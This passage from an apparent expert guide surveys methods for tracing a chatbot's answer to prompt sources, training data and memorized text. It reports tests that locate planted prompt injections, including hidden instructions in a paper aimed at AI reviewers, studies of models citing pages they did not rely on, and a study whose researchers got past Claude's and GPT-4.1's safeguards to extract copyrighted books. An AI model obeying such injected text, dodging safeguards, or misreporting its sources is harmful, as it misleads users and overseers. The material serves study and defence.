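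Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, found two problems with averaging attention over all the tokens in a passage. Much of the attention goes to a few tokens, such as full stops, and attention is split between passages that push the model towards the same answer. Their method averages only the five tokens with the most attention in each passage. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, so that passages supporting the same answer appear together less often.

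The experimenters compared methods on attacks in which they knew which text they had planted. In one test, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words. In another, they planted five false passages for each question, and a search program fetched 50 passages to answer it. Each method had to flag five pieces of text, and precision is the share of those five that contained planted text.

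| Method | Precision, hidden instructions | Seconds | Precision, false passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Single removals | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
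| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Removing one passage at a time did badly because the planted texts duplicated one another. Giving the model each passage alone avoids that problem and is fast, but it misses passages that affect the answer only in combination. When the experimenters planted two texts that worked only together, TracLLM and AttnTrace each found at least 91% of the planted text.

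The true source was always present, as in *DataDignity*, so these figures do not measure the rate of false accusations. A high attention weight means that the model drew on a passage during its computation, but the answer might be the same without that passage. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

An expert can still use a fast method to find passages that may have shaped an answer, then remove them to test whether they did. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-5, using a small Llama model to pick the passages because outsiders can't see GPT-5's attention weights. Removing five passages cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 60% to zero. This confirms that the passages mattered as a group, but doesn't show which of the five were responsible.

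The same approach worked on a real document. Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers to win good reviews from AI systems. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review one such paper of 18,350 words, and the model strongly recommended acceptance. With Llama as the stand-in, AttnTrace ranked the segment with the hidden instruction first and took 36 seconds.

Two papers from 2026 explore other ways to save work. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* traces an answer through patterns of activity inside the model. Its test used 12 invented instructions and eight questions, each meant to trigger one instruction. The relevant instruction's share of the attribution was always higher than it was for a neutral question, though not necessarily the largest of the 12.

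Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out that earlier shortcuts come with no guarantee of accuracy for modern models. They fade each source out gradually by reducing the attention it can receive, and use derivatives at the full prompt to predict the effect of complete removal. If the higher derivatives shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability, the number of runs for an error of at most ε grows as

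√(log(1/ε)) / ε

The formula does not include the number of sources, so halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the work whether the prompt has a hundred sources or a million. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

Liaw and colleagues ran a proof of concept with one question, 12 paragraphs and a model of about one billion weights. They note that testing all 12 paragraphs directly might have been faster. To use their method, an expert would need access to the model's internals and some evidence that the disputed model is stable. The method estimates the effect of removing a single paragraph, so even accurate estimates are close to zero for duplicates.

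### The model's own words as a source

A model uses the earlier part of its answer to produce the rest, which can hide the influence of a source in the prompt. Suppose the chatbot answers, "14 of 60 schools failed a lead test. That is 23%." If the expert measures the probability of "23%" with the first sentence in place, deleting the article changes that probability little, because the model can calculate the percentage from the first sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with an answer that gives a man's year of birth and then his age.

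In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used integrated gradients to measure how much attribution goes to the words the model has already written. This method adds up gradients as the input changes from a blank baseline to the real text. Over 120 general-knowledge questions, the model's own words received 29% of the attribution, the user's question 25%, the standing instructions 10%, and formatting markers the remaining 36%.

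Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading such a result as an explanation of how the prompt shaped the answer. An investigator might see that most of the credit went to the model's own earlier words and conclude that the source document did not matter. But those words may themselves have come from the document. They do help to predict the next word, so the method isn't at fault.

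To measure the prompt's influence, the analyst has to hold the earlier words fixed and divide the credit among the prompt tokens only. When Nguyen did this, the ranking of prompt tokens changed too. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the previous one, and the two top fives shared a little over half their tokens. Switching from a word's log-probability to its plain probability changed the ranking even more, with a correlation of 0.47. Nguyen therefore wants analysts to report, with every attribution, the score it explains, what stayed fixed, the target words, how the model generates text, and which inputs could receive credit.

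Holding earlier words fixed solves only part of the problem, because it also blocks any influence that passes through those words. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, often at length, before they answer, so the article might affect the answer only through an early step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses a method called CAGE to trace influence through those steps.

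CAGE first scores how much each sentence that the model wrote depends on the prompt and on every earlier sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Then it multiplies the shares along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the paths. With the direct shares in a matrix A, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. In the water example, suppose the sentence with "14 of 60" depends 80% on the article and 20% on the question. The sentence with "23%" depends 90% on the sentence before it and 10% directly on the question. The article's total influence on "23%" is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the question has the other 28%. A method that counts only direct influence would give the article nothing.

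Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems into which they had inserted irrelevant sentences. They measured what fraction of the relevant sentences received roughly their fair share of the credit. CAGE improved this fraction in 17 of 20 comparisons with methods that count only direct influence, by 40% on average. When CAGE used single removals on the Qwen 3 8B model, the fraction rose from 0.23 to 0.43. In all 80 of the main deletion comparisons, removing the sentences CAGE ranked highest lowered the answer's probability faster than removing those the competing method ranked highest.

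The rescaling seriously limits CAGE's use as evidence. The prompt's shares always add up to 100%, so CAGE cannot show that the answer came from the model's weights. The negative scores it drops may also matter, for instance if a page made the figure less likely. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified picture of influence, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

The expert can also delete the article and have the model write its reasoning and answer again. Comparing many new answers with and without the article captures the influence that passes through intermediate steps. This measures something different from scoring the original words, so she should say which test she ran.

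### Prompts that deletion makes unnatural

*Did the Model Use That?* accepts removal as the reference standard only if it leaves the task unchanged, and even a small deletion can change it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that introduces John, then Charlie, and then mentions where "he" sometimes travels. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. In the water case, the parents' page might refer to "the 14 schools named in the article", which makes less sense without the article. The answer's probability could then fall because the prompt has become confusing. Wang and colleagues add that context length can itself affect the probabilities.

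Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion by averaging over the tokens that could have stood in the same place. Let P be the prompt, R the answer, and P′ the prompt with another token in position i. The score is

Aᵢ = log [ p(R | P) / Σ p(R | P′) B(P′) ]

where the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. B(P′) is the probability of that token given the rest of the prompt, which Shilpika and colleagues calculate from the model's own predictions with Bayes' rule. Natural replacements count for a lot and absurd ones for almost nothing. A negative score means that the answer would have been more probable, on average, with another token in that position.

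The method replaces one token at a time, so it can't show the effect of a whole article, and summing over the vocabulary takes a lot of computation. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven prompts and eight models with fewer than two billion weights. To test a whole article, the expert can replace it with an unrelated news story of the same length, then repeat the test with several others. If the drop appears only when she leaves a gap, the gap may have caused it.

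### What an outsider needs to repeat the test

The opposing side's expert should be able to reproduce every number. For that she needs:

- the exact model version, because a provider can change the model behind a product name;
- the full prompt as the model received it, including hidden instructions, earlier messages and the fetched pages in their original order;
- the original answer and any reasoning the model wrote before it;
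- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens;
- the log-probability of every token in the disputed statement, for the original prompt and for each altered one;
- the rule for dividing the prompt into sources, the list of removals, and any replacement text.

She first runs the unaltered prompt. If the log-probabilities differ clearly from the recorded ones, she has the wrong model, prompt or settings, and the later comparisons mean little.

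Someone who has access to the model only through a company's programming interface (API) may lack much of this. Shilpika and colleagues note that log-probabilities are easy to obtain when a model runs locally, but not through a chatbot or vendor API. Attention weights and gradients are also unavailable. The expert can paste the fetched pages into a new prompt, but without the provider's hidden instructions she is testing a reconstruction of the original prompt.

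An investigator can sample several answers to each version of a prompt and count how often they change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) does this with five answers per version. In one example, a word problem about a jigsaw puzzle, removing the puzzle's size and the players' speeds changed only one answer in five. The other four were still "1", although the prompt no longer contained the numbers needed to calculate it. With one change in five answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 72%. Five answers may be enough to rank the parts of a prompt roughly, but they are too few to serve as evidence about any single part.

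Smaller effects require more samples to detect. In the first example above, deleting the article lowers the probability of the figure from 88% to 38%, and about six answers per version would bring that difference to twice its standard error. Deleting the parents' page lowers it only from 88% to 82%, and reaching the same threshold would take about 280 answers per version. With log-probabilities, the expert would need one run per version.

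*TracLLM* offers another substitute, scoring each new answer by how much its wording overlaps with the original. This measure is also weaker, because answers with the same meaning, such as "14 of 60" and "fourteen schools", can share few words. An open-weight stand-in like the one Wang and colleagues used can supply log-probabilities, but it has its own training data. If the disputed model learned the schools' results in training and the stand-in didn't, the article will look essential when tested on the stand-in even though it made no difference to the disputed model's answer.

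## Checking whether a cited source was used

The chatbot in the water case cited the parents' association for its figure. In many systems, the model generates such a citation one token at a time, like the rest of the answer. The citation is therefore a generated statement about the model's sources, not a log of what the model used, and it can be wrong.

In other systems, described in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), the model writes an answer without citations, and a second search then looks for matching pages to cite. A page found this way may support the answer, but the citation is not evidence that the page shaped it. An expert should therefore start by asking the provider when its system adds citations.

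If the model wrote the citation along with the answer, anyone can first check whether the cited page supports the sentence by reading both. Checking whether the model relied on the page requires an experiment on the model.

### Four kinds of citation

Wallat and colleagues distinguish four cases. For the link to the parents' association, they would look like this:

| | The model relied on the page | The model did not rely on the page |
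|---|---|---|
| **The page supports "14 of 60"** | Correct and faithful: the model took the figure from the page | Correct but post-rationalized: the model had the figure from its training or from the newspaper's article, then linked a page that agrees |
| **The page does not support "14 of 60"** | The model used the page but misread it, for example by miscounting a list of schools | The page only mentions school water, and the model got the figure elsewhere |

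An investigator can read the cited page to check whether it contains a figure the model gave, but this doesn't show whether the model used the page. A model that copied the figure from the page can produce exactly the same text and link as one that learned it in training.

The paper formally defines a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A citation to a page the model misread fails the second condition, so it would not count as faithful. But the misread page still shaped the answer, so it is more useful to assess support and reliance separately when using citations as evidence.

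Wallat and colleagues also give two tests that a faithful citation should pass. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or turn to other evidence, including its memory. If someone adds irrelevant material to the prompt and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. The first test is hard to fail because, when the answer doesn't change, an outsider can't tell whether the model switched to another source or never used the cited one.

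### Planting words in the wrong document

For their experiment, Wallat and colleagues used the second test. They chose Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The experiment had three steps:

1. Give the model a question and five retrieved passages, and record its answer and citations.
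2. Copy a cited statement, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document.
3. Run the model again and see whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common and affects up to 57% of citations.

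That figure is the share of citations that followed the planted words. The share of citations in ordinary answers that name a page the model didn't use could be higher or lower. It could be lower if the model relied on the page it cited in the first run and followed the planted words only in the second, and higher if a model that answered from memory kept citing the original page because that page matches the answer better than a few pasted words do.

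### The controlled reproduction

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a control the original lacked. They also asked whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful.

They compared four open-weight models. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. The other three, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, are search agents that other researchers built from it by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. All three were rewarded for correct final answers, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. None was rewarded for citing the right passage.

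Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages per question. Each sentence of an answer had to end with exactly one citation. They took the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence, added them to a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. A case counted only if the matching sentence in the new answer cited the altered passage.

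In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

The control is a run on the same passages without the planted words. The effect of the plant is

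P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

For passages that the search had fetched but the sentence did not cite, the results were:

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
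| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the first column as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, although the rate for QAMPARI was closer to one in eleven. The rate on web pages was about one in 35. They can't say whether the kind of text or the longer answers explain the difference.

Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the original model on any dataset. R-Search was slightly worse on all four datasets, and the difference of three percentage points on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, but it could have missed a change of two or three.

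Several features of the design limit how far these results apply to search agents in normal use. Developers trained the agents to search in several rounds, but in this test an agent that would normally have searched again could only decline to answer. Search-R1 declined 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the rates come from partly different questions. Each agent also differs from the original model in both its training data and its rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

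The models may also have cited the altered passage because they were following the prompt, which told them to answer only from the passages. After the planting, the altered passage does contain words from the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility, but they did not check a sample of cases by hand. The objection is weak for a fragment like "Heath Ledger plays the", which doesn't answer the question, but it would be strong for "14 of 60 schools failed", because the altered passage would then support the statement. An expert who uses this test should therefore plant words that do not state the disputed fact.

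### What the control does to the 57% figure

The control does not explain the drop from 57% to 14%. Deleting the planted words from a passage that was already in the prompt restores the original prompt, so a model that always picks the most probable token repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control rate is therefore zero, and subtracting it changes nothing. For random documents, the control rate was also close to zero, at 17 citations in 7,625 runs.

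The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. If the experimenter counts any citation of the altered document, anywhere in the answer, the original model's rate is between 79% and 90%. Without the planted statement, the rate is 100%, because the experimenter picked documents that the answer cited. Subtracting the control therefore gives a negative effect on all four datasets. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the effect was positive again, between 10.6 and 19.7 points. So the 55% in the original experiment is meaningful only if the count was equally strict. Wallat and colleagues do describe looking for citations of the planted statement itself.

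Part of the drop probably comes from which answers were counted. Wallat and colleagues recovered the old statement in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and they based their rate for random documents on only those answers. If the 57% is also based on only those answers, and no other answer cited the altered document, the share among all answers is between 36% and 40%, still more than twice 14%. The two experiments also used different models, prompts and search methods, and their results don't show how much each difference contributed. Neither figure is a general error rate for citations, so an expert has to run the test on the model in dispute.

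### How planted words can attract a citation

An experiment in *How Do LLMs Cite?* by van Dort and Heuss (2026) suggests a mechanism. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. Then they copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured how much this changed how likely the model was to start a citation rather than end the sentence.

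Many parts of the model contributed to the citation, including an early step that matched names between the document and the question. For example, if the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question reflected the match. Swapping those values between runs was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both. The values at the answer word were not among the most influential.

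Van Dort and Heuss could also change the citations without changing the answers much. Strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening some of them by 40% removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations, with a small loss of accuracy. This suggests that the model produces the answer and the citation by partly separate routes. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and van Dort and Heuss did not trace how it produces the answer, so they could not measure how much the two routes overlap.

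### How often deployed assistants cite pages that don't support them

Most studies of commercial systems measure only correctness. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from online expert forums to ten models with web search and compared each citing sentence with the page it linked to. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared each claim in the summaries that Google shows above its search results with the cited pages. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested search tools and "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied the questions behind 40 newly accepted papers.

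| Systems | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models with web search | The sentence distorts the linked page or has no basis in it | 30.6% of citations (12.3% to 44.9% by model) |
| Google AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | The cited pages contradict the claim, conflict about it or do not contain it | 11.0% of claims |
| GPT-5 deep research, August 2025 | The linked page does not support the statement | 20.9% of citations |
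| GPT-5 with web search, August 2025 | The linked page does not support the statement | 68.6% of citations |
| Models answering questions from new papers, 2026 | The cited paper covers much less of the question than the answer claims | 34 of 43 claims of a close match |

The rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages a summary cited, so a claim passed even if the supporting page was not the one linked beside it. Their 11.0% includes the 7.0% of claims that did not appear in any text the researchers could retrieve, and they left out social media pages. The 4.1% of claims that the cited pages contradicted or disagreed about is the more reliable part of that figure. Zyskind's high rate covers only claims that a paper nearly or fully answered a question. Reviewers had accepted the papers behind those questions as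 new.

All four studies used language models to judge whether cited sources supported the claims. Xu and colleagues' judge agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 claims. In *DeepTRACE*, the judge's correlation with humans was only 0.62, so its figures are less certain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark with better results, where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

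None of these percentages measures faithfulness, so they can't be meaningfully added to or compared with the one in seven from the planting experiment. A system could reach perfect correctness by replacing every citation with the page that best matches the sentence, whether or not the model had used that page.

Long research reports add another difficulty, because several AI agents handle the material before it reaches the reader. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems by comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source or using a note that had none. The method agreed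 exactly with human reviewers on 76% of 50 sentences. The notes that agents pass to each other are therefore worth requesting in an investigation, because they may name a source that the final report dropped.

### Training and repairing citations

Developers can reduce unsupported citations without retraining. Hirsch and colleagues told the assembling agent not to use uncited material and gave it original excerpts instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by 5%. In Zyskind's tests, the models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims they had made when he asked them to check the papers separately. A second check like this improves correctness but does not show what the model used.

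Training can also target the use of evidence. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a search agent for correct answers and for reasoning that fits the pages it had just retrieved. Compared with a similar Search-R1 model, their agent scored about 14% higher on whether its reasoning fit those pages and about 7.7% higher on whether its answer followed from its reasoning. Its answers were also more accurate. But *Beyond Correctness* does not measure citations, and its test compares the text of the reasoning with the text of the page, so reasoning can pass even if the page had no effect on it.

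Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test during training. The program would add words from the model's answer to an uncited passage, run the model again, and lower the reward if the citation moved to that passage. This would directly penalize citing by matching words, but they have not trained a model this way. A model that passed could still answer from memory and then cite a passage that supports the answer, so the training would need a separate test of whether the model relied on the passage.

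### What the link to the parents' association can prove

If the association's page contains "14 of 60", the link proves that a supporting source exists. The expert should save a copy of the page and establish when the figure first appeared there, since someone may have added it after the chatbot answered. The expert also can't tell from the link whether the page copied the figure from the newspaper.

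To prove that the chatbot's search fetched the page, the expert needs the provider's logs of the original session. The visible links don't show everything the system retrieved. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to evidence that the pages a system visits differ from those it cites, so the newspaper's article may have been in the prompt even though the answer doesn't link to it. Repeating the search on Google can't replace the logs either. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. The expert also can't assume that the chatbot would choose the same sources again because, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes, the main studies of citation quality never tested whether the cited sources stay the same when someone repeats a query.

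To prove that a model relied on a cited source, an investigator has to change the prompt and measure the effect on the answer, removing text and altering figures as context attribution already requires. She can also insert a few harmless words from the answer into an unrelated page. If the citation moves to that page, it is tracking wording and is weak evidence of reliance. If it stays on the original source, it has passed this test, but the model may still have answered from memory.

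This kind of memory can have a large effect. Zyskind replaced the paper closest to a research question with one that shared only its topic, and measured how often the models still described the question as partly studied or left its status unclear. That rate fell by 47 percentage points when the model did not remember the removed paper, but by only 14 points when it did.

The most useful result for the newspaper would be that "14 of 60" stays just as probable without the association's page but becomes improbable without the newspaper's article. That would mean the chatbot relied on the article and cited the wrong source. If the figure stays probable when either page is removed alone, she has to remove both together, because the chatbot may be able to get the figure from either one.

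## Searching the training data and extracting memorized text

If the chatbot still answers "14 of 60" with no web pages in its prompt, the figure must come from the model's weights, and the newspaper's claim is then about training data. Before paying to retrain the model without the article, the expert can check more cheaply whether the article was in the training data, whether the answer matches it, and whether the model can reproduce it.

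### Keyword search with BM25

BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, which here is the disputed answer. A shared word counts for more if few documents contain it, and each repetition within a document adds less than the one before. For a document D and a query Q,

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(w) · f (k + 1) / (f + k (1 − b + bL))

The sum runs over the words w in the query. Here, f is the number of times w occurs in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The constants k and b are often 1.5 and 0.75. For a word that occurs in n of N documents, IDF(w) is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

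In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100,000 of them has an IDF of 2.3, and a word found in 100 has an IDF of 9.2. In a document of average length, five occurrences of a word count 1.9 times as much as a single occurrence. The newspaper's article would therefore score high if it shared a rare word, such as the name of a school, with the answer.

BM25 is fast, and researchers use it as the baseline that more computationally intensive attribution methods should beat. But it doesn't use the model, so a document gets the same score whether or not the model trained on it. It also ignores word order and meaning, so it doesn't match "fourteen" in an article with "14" in an answer.

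### Tracing exact matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches training data for whole runs of words. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest model, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search relies on a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training data in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Identical passages sit next to each other in the index, so the program can look one up much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. It then works in five steps:

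1. Find the longest runs of tokens in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the runs that are long or contain unusual tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each run, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge extracts from the same document.
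5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the answer as the query.

Searching the training data for matches to an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds. When a language model graded the results for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer. Many documents may contain the same words. If the newspaper's article and thirty copies share a sentence with the answer, a random choice of ten includes the article only 32% of the time. Even a run of words that occurs in only one document may be an ordinary phrase that the model could have put together from other sentences. And a document that stated the fact in different words could have had more effect on the model without appearing in the results.

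Small changes of wording can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments of more than 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than that method at ranking the true source near the top. Each renamed item interrupts the match, leaving short pieces that occur in many other documents.

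Exact search works best as evidence of what the training data contains. A search of the complete data can show whether a given sentence was in it and how many documents contained that sentence. For most commercial models, only the developer can run such a search.

### Measuring whether a model can reproduce a passage

An outsider who doesn't have the training data can look for traces of it in the model. Researchers say a model has memorized a passage if its weights encode the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage. Whether memorization makes the weights a copy under the law is a separate question. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to answer it by asking how easily someone can extract the work.

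The standard test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a document and checks whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. Because the model's output is partly random, one attempt can miss a passage that the next would produce. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the probability of the exact continuation, which takes one run of the model and no sampling.

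If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, then p = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is about 40% for 100 tries and 99% for 1,000. If each token had a probability of 0.5, p would be less than one in a quadrillion, and 1,000 tries would almost certainly fail. A long passage is only likely to appear if the model is confident about nearly every token in it.

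### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. The table shows how much of two novels was in passages that met a higher threshold. All three models in the table were trained on both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, p ≥ 1% | Same book, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | Same book, p ≥ 50% |
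|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The test finds almost none of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in a copyright suit against Meta, which makes the Llama models. The book was in the training data, so a failed extraction is not evidence that a model never trained on a text. The result also depends on the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised the share extracted from Llama 3.1 70B from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

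Averages hide large differences between books. Only about 0.6% of random passages from the book collection could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the model had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. A simple program started from "Mr. and Mrs. D", always followed the most probable continuations it found, and got the model to write out nearly all of *Harry Potter*.

As a control, the researchers also tried to extract Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced passages in only four places, all famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The model had presumably learned these from other sources. Extraction shows that the words were in the training data, but not which document they came from.

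### Books in deployed models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, told it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more if the first continuation roughly matched the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers first had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

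They compared the output with the book and counted only near-exact passages with at least 100 matching words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
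| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Settings differed between models, so their results in the table can't be compared directly. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so its result is weak evidence of how much it had memorized. Most of the other experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had trained all four models, and none of the models got past the first step.

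Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these models trained on, so the matches have to serve as evidence of training. Ahmed and colleagues supplied only the opening of a novel. They argue that the matches are valid evidence because a model would almost never produce hundreds of consecutive words of a particular novel by chance.

### How long a match has to be

Short matches don't support that inference. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after the training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the original.

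| Length of the continuation | Reproduced, training passages | False-positive rate, from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For ten tokens, the false-positive rate is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. For 50 tokens, it is close to zero, and the only later passage counted as a false positive turned out to contain text from the training data. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words.

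The same comparison can produce an error rate for a single disputed passage. The expert scores the passage and N control passages that the model can't have trained on, for example by the probability of the exact continuation. She then calculates

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 5,000 controls scores as high as the newspaper's passage, the p-value is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. If the controls are comparable, a test with this threshold would wrongly flag at most 0.02% of passages that the model never trained on. That percentage is not the probability that the accusation is wrong. An expert who tests many passages also has to correct for the number of tests, because each one is another chance of a false positive.

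The controls also help her spot bad prompts. If her prompt includes a paragraph and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot will repeat old and new paragraphs equally well, so the test gives no evidence of memorization.

Requiring an exact match can be too strict. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that 1.42% of Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word from OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57% when small differences were allowed. If the expert allows such differences for the disputed passage, she has to allow them for the controls too.

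### Memorized but practically impossible to extract

With suitable controls, even a tiny probability can indicate memorization. For four older books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a newer book by the same author as the control. They removed quotations of older texts from the newer book, then set the threshold at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to any remaining passage. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

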